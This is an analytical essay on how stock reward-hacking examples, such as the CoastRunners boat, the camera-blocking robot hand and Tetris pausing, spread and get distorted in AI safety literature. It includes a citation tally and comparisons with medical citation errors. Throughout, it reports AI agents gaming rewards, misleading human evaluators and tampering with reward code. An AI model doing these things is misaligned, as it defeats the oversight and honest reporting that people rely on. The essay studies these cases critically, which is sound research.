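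The brick example can also be hard to follow. One reader of Krakovna and colleagues' article had to read the explanation twice to realise that the "bottom" face, whose height earned the reward, was a particular side of the brick and not whichever side was lowest. The same reader wondered why the arm hadn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, which would have raised that face even higher. MIRI later used the article's other three animated cases but not the brick. This is thin evidence, but it fits the idea that an example spreads less easily if people have to read it twice.

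It is more puzzling that the Roomba is less famous than the boat. According to its entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, someone connected a neural network to this robot vacuum cleaner and rewarded it for going fast without hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back. This story is as funny as the boat's and as easy to understand, and it happened in someone's home instead of a video game. But the entry has no video and its source is a tweet, which may explain why it spread less.

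The spreadsheet allows a rough check on the importance of video. Of its 62 entries, 28 have a link in the column for videos and images. Four of the five canonical cases are among them, the exception being Tetris. If someone drew five entries at random, the chance of getting at least four with a link would be

(C(28,4) × 34 + C(28,5)) ÷ C(62,5) ≈ 0.12,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from n. Random choice would do as well about one time in eight, so this supports the idea only weakly. The causation could also run the other way, since people are more likely to look for a video of a case that is already famous.

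The Tetris example shows that a case can spread without a video. A video of the crucial moment would show only a still screen, but "it paused the game so that it wouldn't lose" is a complete joke in one sentence, and anyone who has quit a game in frustration will understand it.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech to a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) recalled that when Amodei found the boat's behaviour, he said that he loved the boat and added, "It explains the safety problem". Clark loved it too, because it seemed to show on a small scale the difficulties they expected from later systems. He told the audience that he saw no difference between the boat and a language model that optimises some confusing reward for being helpful.

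Clark was recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier, in a speech meant to persuade, so the exact words may not be reliable. The general account is plausible, though, because the 2016 post has the same structure, calling the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" and then going straight on to the wider problem. Clark, who co-wrote the post with one other person, also mentions that he was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI, and that experience probably helped the example spread.

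In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) hoped to draw attention to agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function, as CoastRunners had drawn attention to badly specified rewards. They described an agent trained on the game CoinRun, in which the coin that earned the reward always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. It had learned to pursue something else that had always coincided with the reward.

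The team had the boat clip in mind when they published. In reply, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda said he thought a major strength of that clip was "how easily shareable and funny it was". He had found the team's folder of CoinRun videos hard to navigate, and he suggested cutting the videos down to five or ten seconds.

By 2025, audiences had come to expect the boat example. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, opened a short talk with it and remarked that it would be wrong to begin a presentation on reward hacking any other way. Because the boat is the usual example, a speaker doesn't need to compare it with 60 alternatives, and choosing a different one would take some explaining.

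Clark, Nanda, the CoinRun team and Laidlaw all found the boat worth talking about, so their testimony is one-sided, and we have none from people who saw the clip and forgot it. The boat also had advantages that have little to do with its merits as an example. It came early, from a well-known laboratory, and the researchers who published it later became prominent. The available evidence can't separate the effect of these advantages from the effect of a funny video.

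### Why a field might want a standard example

These examples could have spread without anyone exaggerating or hiding a lack of evidence. Academic fields commonly teach from standard examples, such as the runaway trolley in ethics and the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. AI had such examples before the boat. A widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes an imaginary vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dust so that it can collect it again. The boat is a better example than the vacuum cleaner because it is real, and a much better one than the unverified tank story that people told as fact.

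A shared example also makes it easier to compare ideas. Laidlaw used the boat to introduce a problem of definition: people recognise reward hacking when they see it but find it hard to say exactly what it is. The definition he proposed starts from a reference policy π_ref, which stands for the kind of behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. Reward hacking then requires two things. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated over the situations and actions that π_ref produces, and the policy π that results from optimising the proxy must do worse than π_ref on the true reward:

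J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref).

The boat example makes this easy to follow. Suppose π_ref is ordinary human play. People who get further round the course presumably hit more targets, so the score looks like a reasonable proxy for progress. The trained agent scores higher than people do but never finishes, so the example meets both conditions.

Now suppose that the game gave points only for sounding a horn, and that ordinary players who used the horn a lot raced neither better nor worse than the others. An agent that sat at the starting line and honked would meet the second condition but not the first. Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this score would still be hackable, because switching from racing to honking raises the score and lowers the true reward. Under Laidlaw's definition, honking isn't reward hacking, because the score was never a sensible proxy. A reader who already knows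 the boat can see where the two definitions differ without learning a new game. Laidlaw and his colleagues tested their definition in five other environments, so they didn't rely on the boat as evidence.

Krakovna used the stock examples in a similar way, contrasting the boat with the Q*bert agent to distinguish badly designed rewards from badly implemented ones.

This explains why the field has standard examples, but it doesn't show that the boat is a typical failure. Nobody concludes that trolleys often run out of control because the trolley problem is popular, since everyone knows the trolley is made up. The boat incident really happened, so people can more easily mistake its popularity for evidence of how AI systems usually behave.

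One of Branwen's objections to the tank story is that it makes AI failures seem visible, sometimes amusing, and easy to diagnose. The boat gives the same impression, which is partly why it is popular. A failure that looks like success on the screen makes a poor video, so it is unlikely to become a standard example even if it is much more common.

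## How concentrated is the use of examples?

Laidlaw's joke that every presentation on reward hacking has to begin with the boat suggests that people mostly retell the same few stories, but nobody seems to have checked. Four searches found no published count of the specification gaming examples that writers use, and the two closest studies count other things.

*AI safety* (2020) measured the field by searching Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers in eleven areas, including reward hacking. The results give a rough idea of how much researchers publish on reward hacking, but they don't show whether a paper uses the example of the boat, the hand or neither. A paper that mentions the boat in passing may also appear under ethics or policy instead.

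*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined how papers support their claims, but did not count the examples they use. Of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its central claim. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such checks runs from 0 to 27.8 percent, which Navaie considers low enough to conclude that the practice can't be common. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations. This was a pilot, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The full study has a preregistered plan, a random sample of at least 30 papers from four sub-areas, and two coders for each paper. A good count of specification gaming examples would need a similar design.

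### Sixteen works and their examples

A much rougher count covers sixteen works published between 2017 and 2026. A work qualifies if its discussion of specification gaming or reward hacking describes at least one concrete case or experiment. Each case counts once per work, however often it appears. The count covers only those discussions, so a work listed here without the boat may still mention it elsewhere. The rule excludes *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, because it defines specification gaming without describing a case or experiment.

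This is not a fair sample, which would consist of prominent works chosen before anyone looked at their examples. Eight of the sixteen works turned up in web searches that named the boat, and such searches favour works about it. The sample also lacks some of the works that probably have the most readers, including Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, Dan Hendrycks's textbook, the introductory pages of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the *International AI Safety Report*. It contains no talks. Clark's speech and Laidlaw's talk are part of the boat's history because they mention it, so adding them would bias the sample further.

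Ten of the sixteen works use the boat example, most of them in a few sentences. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy report from a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it first in a list of examples. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls it "a classic example", and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) calls it "a well-known case". It is also the first AI example of specification gaming in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023). Broadview Press devotes a case study to it, and *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) bases a philosophical argument on it and one other case. Krakovna and colleagues and Dharna and colleagues describe it alongside the hand and several other examples.

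*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the boat race into a small test that other researchers can run. The agent moves around a track of square tiles and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can go around the track as intended, or step off an arrow tile and back on again, collecting 3 points every two moves. One explanation the paper offers is that the rewards are not potential-based. A potential-based scheme gives every position a value and rewards the agent with the change in value each time it moves. Stepping back then loses the points that stepping forward gained, so going back and forth earns nothing if later rewards count in full. The tile version is a new environment, but it isn't an independent case, because its designers built in the flaw to reproduce OpenAI's problem.

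*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) makes the oddest use of the boat, as training data rather than as evidence or an illustration for human readers. The study trained language models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, to see whether this would prevent wider misbehaviour in models that later learned to hack. One sample document opens with OpenAI's 2016 video of the boat, though the experiment itself uses coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Counting works is safer than counting individual texts, because if one in a thousand of these documents opened with the boat, this project alone would contain about 56 retellings.

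The hand appears in three works, two of which tell both stories. The third, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), uses it to show that learning from human feedback can still lead to reward hacking. The hand suits this paper better than the boat does because the paper concerns systems that learn from human judgements, and the boat did not learn from them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* retells only the story of the flipped brick, which had opened an article by Krakovna and colleagues two months earlier.

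Four works use none of the canonical cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models that had learned minor forms of gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that determined their reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a study in which training on human feedback made models better at persuading evaluators to accept wrong answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares exploit rates in two related models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) lists experiments on text-based games and on coding tasks that a model can pass only by breaking a rule.

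| Work | Year | Canonical cases | Other cases or experiments (selection) | Found by a search naming the boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | 2017 | Boat | – | Yes |
| Krakovna and colleagues | 2020 | Boat, hand, brick | Sliding walker | No |
| *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* | 2020 | Brick | – | Yes |
| CSET | 2021 | Boat | – | Yes |
| Ngo and colleagues | 2022 | Hand | Language models that exploit a learned reward | No |
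| Hadshar | 2023 | Boat | Algorithm that predicts health costs | Yes |
| Dung | 2023 | Boat | False and offensive statements by ChatGPT | No |
| *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | 2024 | Boat | – | Yes |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | 2025 | None | Reward tampering | Yes |
| *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* | 2025 | Boat | – | Yes |
| Broadview Press | 2025 | Boat | – | Yes |
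| *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* | 2025 | None | Persuasive wrong answers | No |
| *EvalSafetyGap* | 2026 | None | Exploit rates in two DeepSeek models | No |
| Dharna and colleagues | 2026 | Boat, hand | StarCraft, Pokémon and others | No |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | 2026 | Boat | Coding problems with incorrect tests | No |
| *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* | 2026 | None | Text-based games, coding tasks | No |

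### How far the boat is ahead

The boat appears in ten of the sixteen works (63 percent) and the hand in three (19 percent). Two works use both, and five use neither. None of the discussions counted describes the Tetris case or the Q*bert bug, which are two of the five canonical cases.

If we exclude the eight works found through searches that named the boat, the boat appears in four of the remaining eight and the hand in three, so the boat's lead shrinks to one work. Three of the eight contain neither example. Two of the eight, the article by Krakovna and colleagues and Dung's paper, were also obvious places to look for famous cases. Among the other six, the boat and the hand appear in two works each, and three works contain neither.

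Even if the sixteen works were a perfectly random sample, the confidence interval for ten out of sixteen would run from 39 to 82 percent, using Navaie's method. That range doesn't account for bias in how the works were chosen, so the real uncertainty is larger. The boat is clearly a common choice, but the tally can't establish that most writers on the subject use it.

The sample is too small to show whether some kinds of publication use the boat example more often than others. Twelve of the sixteen publications are research papers, surveys or long technical reports, and seven of those use it. The other four are a company article, a policy report, a digest of AI ethics research and a classroom case study, and three of those use it. If one of those three had used a different example, the smaller group would have had the lower share.

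The difference between periods is larger. All eight works from before 2025 use at least one canonical case, compared with four of the eight from 2025 and 2026. Five of the older works but only three of the newer ones came from searches that named the boat, so the search method may explain part of the difference. The four newer works without a canonical case deal mainly with language models, for which a boat in a video game is a less natural example.

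The tally counts every work equally, from an article on a major company's website to a specialised preprint, although their readerships must differ enormously. Weighting by academic citations would help with the preprints but would miss most people who read the article or worked through the case study in a classroom.

The sixteen works are also less independent than they look in the table. At least seven of the other fifteen draw on the article by Krakovna and colleagues or on the spreadsheet behind it. Hadshar, Dung and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* each tell the boat story and then refer the reader to a database for the rest, which Hadshar puts at more than 70 examples. Krakovna is an author of both works that use the boat and the hand together, so that pairing may partly reflect one person's choices.

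The boat leads even though suitable alternatives exist. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose rider earned rewards for approaching a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so the rider learned to circle the goal. This is very nearly the same failure as the boat's, and a published research paper described it eighteen years earlier. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites that paper in a list of research on such rewards, but uses the boat as its example.

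### The effective number of cases

A plain count of different cases is a poor measure of variety, because a case that one writer mentions once counts as much as the boat. The effective number of cases corrects for this. It is the number of equally used cases that would give the same concentration of mentions. If case i has a share pᵢ of all mentions, the effective number is

N = 1 ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ².

The sum in this formula is the probability that two mentions picked at random are about the same case, if the same mention can be picked twice. If writers used five cases equally often, the sum would be 1/5 and the formula would give 5. If every mention were about the boat, the sum and the result would both be 1. Ecologists use the same calculation to describe how many species effectively share a habitat, and economists use the sum to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

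Suppose, as an invented example, that a survey finds 100 mentions. The boat has 40, the hand 25 and Tetris 15, and ten other cases have 2 each. The sum is

0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 10 × 0.02² = 0.249,

so the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.249, or about 4. The survey found thirteen cases, but a reader would meet the same story twice in a row as often as if there were only four.

The ten rare cases contribute only 0.004 to the sum. Spreading their 20 mentions over twenty obscure cases instead of ten would raise the number of different cases from 13 to 23 but leave the effective number at about 4. A longer list therefore adds little variety if writers keep choosing the most common cases. But the formula gives rare cases little weight by design. A related measure based on entropy, which gives them more weight, comes to about 6 for the same invented survey.

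In the real tally, the canonical cases have 15 mentions: 10 for the boat, 3 for the hand and 2 for the brick. The effective number is

15² ÷ (10² + 3² + 2²) = 225 ÷ 113 ≈ 2.0.

Excluding the works found through searches that named the boat leaves 4 mentions of the boat, 3 of the hand and 1 of the brick, and raises the figure to 64 ÷ 26, or about 2.5. With or without those works, the figure is well below the five it would be if the canonical cases were used equally often.

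These figures can't be compared with the 4 in the invented survey, because that survey included cases outside the canonical five. Including such cases for the real works would change their figures considerably. For instance, the chapter on gamed rewards by Dharna and colleagues describes at least four that no other work in the table does. Agents in StarCraft II earned points for damaging enemies, so they let the enemies' shields recover and damaged them again. A Pokémon player rewarded for seeing new screens stayed near some animated water and flowers, which kept producing them. A program that was supposed to set fair challenges for two agents appeared to make things easy for one and hard for the other, because its reward depended on the gap between their scores. A network that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back hid the details of the photograph in faint patterns on the map.

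With these four included, there are 19 mentions and the effective number is 361 ÷ 117, or about 3.1. One anthology has raised the effective number by half, and including the rest of its anecdotes would raise it further. A figure for concentration therefore can't be interpreted without a list of the eligible cases. Anthologies also make the figure less representative of ordinary usage, since most writers need one example rather than twenty-six.

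### Mentioning the boat and relying on it

In a tally, a passing mention of an example counts as much as an example that an argument is based on. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether a work's conclusion would still hold if the boat story were false.

Most of the ten works would change very little without the boat example. CSET, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* use it to explain a concept, and the bicycle example would work just as well. The boat inspired a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, but the test would still be valid because anyone can check that the tiles reward stepping back and forth. Broadview Press would have to write a new case study.

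Dung relies on the boat much more heavily, using it and ChatGPT as present-day examples to learn about the risks of future AI. Dung counts a system as misaligned if it doesn't pursue the goals its designers intended, and so first has to rule out plain incompetence. For the boat, Dung argues that racing looks easier than finding the exact movements that maximise the score, and that a weaker agent might have missed the exploit and raced as intended. This is plausible, but OpenAI's post reports no weaker agent that did so.

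Dung then draws five lessons from the two examples, and they depend on the boat to different degrees.

- Misalignment can be hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect. The boat supports the point about prediction, because its designers expected neither the failure nor the form it took. Dung concedes that detecting it was trivial, and supplies an imaginary version in which the targets lie elsewhere and the boat finishes the race, only too slowly.
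- Misalignment can be hard to fix. The evidence here is mostly ChatGPT, which went on making false statements although OpenAI had strong reasons to stop it.
- Misalignment doesn't depend on one method of training. Dung compares the boat with GPT-3, which learned by predicting text, and with ChatGPT, which also learned from human feedback. The comparison needs a system trained on a programmed reward, but it doesn't have to be this one.
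- Misaligned systems tend to be less useful. ChatGPT illustrates this, along with an invented self-driving car that undervalues its passengers' safety.
- Some misalignment is the default result of machine learning. Dung infers this partly from the other lessons and partly from the effort that designers usually need to get a reward right.

Dung could replace the boat with another game-playing agent and keep nearly all of the argument, and the paper cites five other studies of reward hacking in games. The exception is the last lesson. It is a claim about what usually happens, so replacing one example with another wouldn't make it stronger. Dung acknowledges that other cases might have features these two lack, or might show that some of these two cases' features are not typical.

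Ngo and colleagues rely even less on the hand example than Dung does on the boat example. They next cite language models whose text scored very highly under a learned reward but badly with human raters, which supports the same point about learning from human feedback. The warnings that follow, about market manipulation and faked scientific results, are explicitly hypothetical.

Hadshar's review gives some idea of how much people who worry about AI rely on such cases. Hadshar judges the evidence for specification gaming to be strong, based partly on theoretical models, similar behaviour in schools and hospitals, and a deployed medical algorithm that used past spending to predict how ill patients were and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Most of the clear AI examples, Hadshar notes, come from toy environments like CoastRunners. Hadshar also interviewed six existential risk researchers,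 none of them sceptics, about the wider argument that AI systems might seek power. Several said that empirical evidence was only a small part of their reasons for concern. One put the weight at perhaps 60 percent for conceptual arguments and 40 percent for empirical examples, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

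## Do the retellings match the originals?

Counting mentions doesn't show whether writers tell the stories correctly. Some changes, such as renaming the boat's targets, don't affect a story's lesson, but others make the story support claims that the original report doesn't. One way to tell the difference is to restore the original detail and check whether the writer's point still holds.

### Why was the boat on fire?

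Three later versions of the boat story can be compared with OpenAI's original 2016 post. Broadview Press wrote one for students. Gwern Branwen included a one-line version among the real examples in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Clark, who co-wrote the original post, retold the story in his 2025 speech.

| Detail | OpenAI, 2016 | Broadview Press, 2025 | Branwen | Clark, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
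| Game | CoastRunners, a web game | CoastRunners, "an Atari boat racing game" | A boat race | A video game |
| Place | Isolated lagoon | Secluded lagoon | Not given | Centre of the course |
| What the boat hits | Three targets that reappear | Targets that reappear | Targets | A "high-score barrel" |
| Collisions | With other boats | Mentioned without detail | Not mentioned | With walls |
| Fire | The boat scores well despite it | The boat scores well despite it | Not mentioned | The boat sets itself on fire to reach the barrel again |
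| Score | Higher than any normal finish; 20 percent above human players on average | About 20 percent above human players | Not given | A high score, no figure |

The Broadview Press case study stays close to the post. It wrongly labels the game as an Atari game, but that would mislead only someone trying to find the game and repeat the experiment. It matters slightly more that the case study gives the 20 percent figure but omits the more informative comparison, that circling scored higher than any normal finish could.

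Branwen's line is accurate about what the boat did, but it describes the points for targets as "reward-shaping", as Krakovna and colleagues also do. That term suggests that someone added the points to guide the agent, whereas OpenAI used the game's own score. The practical lesson is therefore to check borrowed metrics as well as home-made ones.

Most of Clark's changes are harmless. The lagoon may well have been near the centre of the course, a target may have looked like a barrel, and no argument depends on whether the boat hit walls or other boats. The change to the fire matters more, because it makes the fire a means of scoring. In 2016 the boat got its high score "despite repeatedly catching on fire", but in the speech it would "set itself on fire so it could run over the high score barrel again".

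OpenAI trained the agent on points, so fire could affect what it learned only by changing how many points it collected. If burning didn't affect the score, training did nothing to discourage it, and if burning slowed the boat down, the agent scored well in spite of the handicap. Clark's version is right only if the fire, or the crash that caused it, helped the boat to score, perhaps by turning it round faster. This is possible, since Clark saw the agent at work and may remember something that he and Amodei left out of the post. But the post doesn't mention any benefit, and the word "despite" suggests that the fire was a hindrance.

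Clark also said the boat was "willing to keep setting itself on fire" to achieve its goal. This makes it sound as if the agent weighed the damage against the points and accepted it. The wording suits the speech, in which Clark urged his audience to see AI systems as "a real and mysterious creature" rather than predictable machines. The original post isn't entirely neutral either, since it describes an agent that "subverts" its environment, but it doesn't suggest the agent was prepared to suffer for its score.

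Clark's comparison between the boat and a language model would still hold with the original details restored, because it depends only on the boat earning a high score without doing the task. He also named the 2016 post, so his listeners could check his account against it. But the speech would be poor evidence that AI systems will accept harm to themselves in pursuit of a goal, because the experiment didn't test that.

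Losing context can strengthen a story even when the wording is plain. For instance, the AI Incident Database's "post-deployment" label makes an internal experiment sound like a failure of a system in use. None of the three retellings in the table includes OpenAI's remark that imperfect proxies often work well. A writer can safely omit that remark when only explaining what a proxy is, but not when arguing that proxies usually fail.

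### The hand and the wrong paper

Krakovna and colleagues credit the robot hand to the research paper by Christiano and colleagues, which doesn't contain it. Branwen makes the same mistake, giving the title of OpenAI's blog post but crediting it to "Christiano et al 2017". The confusion is understandable, because the post and the paper came out of the same project and Paul Christiano co-wrote both.

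The error doesn't change what happened to the hand, but it makes the case look better documented than it is. The paper specifies networks, training settings and numbers of human judgements, and a reader who sees it cited in a footnote may reasonably assume that these details apply to the hand. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, a study of the spread of figures about farming and water, treats this kind of error as a separate category. It follows chains of citations to their ends and calculates what proportion stop at a document that doesn't contain the claim, or that contains it without a source. A chain about the hand that ends at the 2017 paper is of the first kind, although in this case the right document is easy to find.

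Branwen describes the arm's behaviour carefully. The arm "learns to move" to a position that looks right but is really between the camera and the goal, and Branwen explains that the reward came from a network that predicted human evaluations. Branwen doesn't attribute any desires to the arm, but doesn't mention the repair either.

The original can be read as supporting the claim that the robot meant to deceive people. OpenAI's 2017 post says that agents may adopt "policies that trick the evaluators", and that the robot put its manipulator in front of the object "so that it only appeared to be grasping it". But "so that" can introduce either a purpose or a result, so the sentence could mean that the robot planned to mislead people, or only that its hand ended up where it seemed on the screen to be grasping the object.

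The evidence supports only the result. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the evaluators' choices reach the agent only through the predicted rewards. Training could therefore select a misleading position even if the agent did not represent a person, a camera or a false belief.

OpenAI does not report moving the camera, which would have been an informative test. If the hand had merely learned to stop at a certain spot, it would have stayed there, and the evaluators would have seen the gap from the new angle. It would have been much more surprising if the hand had shifted to keep blocking the view, though even this might only show that it had learned a more general rule about positions.

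Some people use "deceive" for any behaviour that wins rewards by giving an observer a false impression, and the hand did deceive its evaluators in that sense. The safeguard, which relied on human approval, failed whether or not the hand intended to mislead anyone. But intention matters for predicting what happens next. A system that was trying to mislead people might look for another trick once the white lines had exposed the first, while a system that had drifted into a rewarded position would just stop being rewarded for it. OpenAI says that the lines solved "this particular problem", which fits the simpler explanation that the hand had drifted into position, but doesn't prove it.

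This is also why it matters whether a retelling mentions the repair. The failure alone is enough to show that human judges can reward the wrong thing. But a writer who used it to suggest that such failures go unnoticed or resist correction would have to leave out that the researchers noticed this one and fixed it with a few lines on the screen.

### A story with no original

The tank story has changed a lot in retelling, and nobody has a first-hand report to check the versions against. In those that Branwen collected, the research takes place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and the photographs show American tanks, Soviet tanks or plywood cut-outs. In one version, the researchers discover their mistake within hours. In another, from a 2002 university lecture, the army puts the network into real tanks, which do nothing on sunny days and start "firing like crazy" when the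 sky is overcast. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network.

The tank story probably began as a question from the audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk, given about fifty years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He had said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen connects the talk with research by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on detecting tanks in aerial photographs. Their image processing removed differences in overall brightness, so their system may have been unable to make this mistake.

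Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. The researchers therefore couldn't publish the results that might have answered Fredkin. Branwen suggests that people kept repeating Fredkin's question until it became a statement. The reconstruction is plausible, but it relies on one man's memory after half a century, and Branwen inferred the link between that memory and Kanal's project. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to trace the story, ruled out a widely reused collection of tank data as the source because the story was already in print in 1992.

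In a 1992 article, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the approach to AI that uses neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book published the same year, in very similar language but without the words "legend of", so a reader of the book would have taken it for history.

Neil Fraser, who retold the tank story in 1998, admitted that it might be apocryphal but added that "it doesn't really matter", because it illustrated the problem perfectly. But Branwen found a real case that illustrates the same problem. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described a project to recognise 54 classes of insects, in which students photographed the specimens one class at a time. The insects were in alcohol, where different bubbles formed on different days, and the network learned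 to identify the classes by the bubbles instead of the insects.

A story can be distorted even when a first-hand report exists. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They were testing whether people would spot the fault with the help of a tool that explained the network's decisions. A 2017 article retold this as if the network had learned the wrong thing by accident. Branwen was able to catch the error by using the original paper, and anyone can use OpenAI's post to question the burning boat in Clark's speech, but the tank story has no first-hand report to check against.

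Quoting the original next to the retelling is a simple precaution. In Branwen's list, the Lego-stacking arm knocks the blocks over. Popov and colleagues wrote that it flipped one brick, but the list includes their passage directly below. The list has no quotation from Murphy's paper on his Tetris program. The statement that the program "learns" to pause makes a search procedure sound like a system that learned from experience, and readers have to look up the paper to find out that it wasn't.

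### What happened in medicine

Two medical studies examined this kind of distortion on a much larger scale. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) followed a single claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg searched 766 papers for statements on the subject, found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules, and mapped 675 citations among them. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17 percent of the papers, including all those with original data on the question.

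Ten papers had original data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to this group, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Greenberg found no paper that tried to refute the critical results, which other researchers mostly ignored.

Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another, and found that 63 percent of more than 220,000 paths ran through a single review. Paths multiply quickly, which inflates the total. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites three experiments, those 13 citations create 30 paths from a later paper to an experiment. The 63 percent share is more informative than the total because it shows how widely a mistake in that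 review could spread.

Some papers also changed what their sources had reported. One study found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Another proposed that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, nine were to papers that did not mention timing. Citing the 2017 paper for the robot hand is the same kind of mistake.

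Leung, Macdonald and colleagues started from a source instead of a claim. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. In 2017 the team published an analysis in the same journal of the 608 citations that the letter had received by then, classifying how each one used it. Inverse reports that 439 cited the letter in support of the safety of opioids. According to The Washington Times (2017), 491 left out that the patients were in hospital. Even if these two groups overlapped as little as possible, at least

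439 + 491 − 608 = 322

of the citations did both, which is more than half.

The hospital setting mattered because doctors later prescribed opioids to people who took them at home for chronic pain. One of the citing articles, quoted by CBS News, claimed that pain patients without a history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". In WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, the team says it believes these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by calming doctors' fears. The study documents how writers used the letter, but it can't show how many prescriptions resulted.

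The literature on specification gaming shares some of these features. The DeepMind article by Krakovna and colleagues is a hub, like Greenberg's review, and MIRI cited it instead of the original reports. Labeling the boat example "post-deployment" leaves out its original setting, much as the citing articles left out that the patients were in hospital.

Greenberg's case differs because the papers he studied passed over published experiments that contradicted them, whereas no known experiment contradicts the reports of the boat or the hand. The nearest equivalent is leaving out a success, for example by citing the paper by Christiano and colleagues only for a robot that fooled its judges. The paper's main result was that, with 700 human judgements per task, their method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robotics tasks.

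The medical letter and the AI examples are also used for different purposes. Doctors needed to know how often patients became addicted, so a citation that misused the letter could lead to a bad decision. Most writers who mention the boat are explaining a concept, and their explanation would still hold if they put the lagoon in the wrong place or added a barrel that wasn't in the original. The medical studies are a closer parallel when writers use the boat or the hand to make claims about how AI systems usually behave or what they want.

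Finally, both medical studies tried to cover a whole body of citations, so they could report how common each distortion was. Three versions of the boat story are too few to show that. A study that could would collect every work that tells either story and record where it sets the events, whether it suggests intention, and whether it mentions the repair to the hand. It would have to include works that cite the 2017 research paper, because a search for citations of OpenAI's blog post would miss those that got the source wrong.

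## Does repeating an example add evidence?

Retelling an example can mislead readers even when the retelling is accurate. Someone who reads about the boat in ten articles may feel far better informed than someone who reads about it once, although both have learned about a single experiment. How much evidence the repetition adds depends on whether the articles report separate observations and on which claim the reader wants to test.

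### Ten cases or ten citations

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. For evidence E and rival hypotheses H and H′, it is

LR = P(E | H) ÷ P(E | H′),

where P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. A reader who has just learned E should multiply the earlier odds on H by this ratio.

Let H be the claim that agents often game the scores they train on, and H′ the claim that they rarely do. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one well-documented case favours H by 2 to 1. A reader who started at even odds should now think H about 67 percent likely. If nine more cases turn up, each equally telling and all independent, the ratios multiply to

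2¹⁰ = 1,024,

and the reader should be 99.9 percent sure of H. Independence here means that if we already knew which hypothesis was true, the outcome of one experiment would tell us nothing about the outcome of another.

We can't multiply likelihood ratios this way for ten citations of one case. Whether a tenth writer mentions the boat depends on what that writer has read and whether the clip is funny. The tenth mention is about as likely if gaming is common as if it is rare, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. Heavy reuse is at most weak evidence against H. Writers would have plenty of new cases to choose from if gaming were common, but they also reuse standard examples for convenience.

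Repetition does help if the people who repeat a story also check it. Suppose that the event has a probability of 0.6 under H and 0.3 under H′, and that a report of it appears nine times in ten if it happened and one time in ten if it didn't. Because the report could be wrong, it favours H by only

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 1.7.

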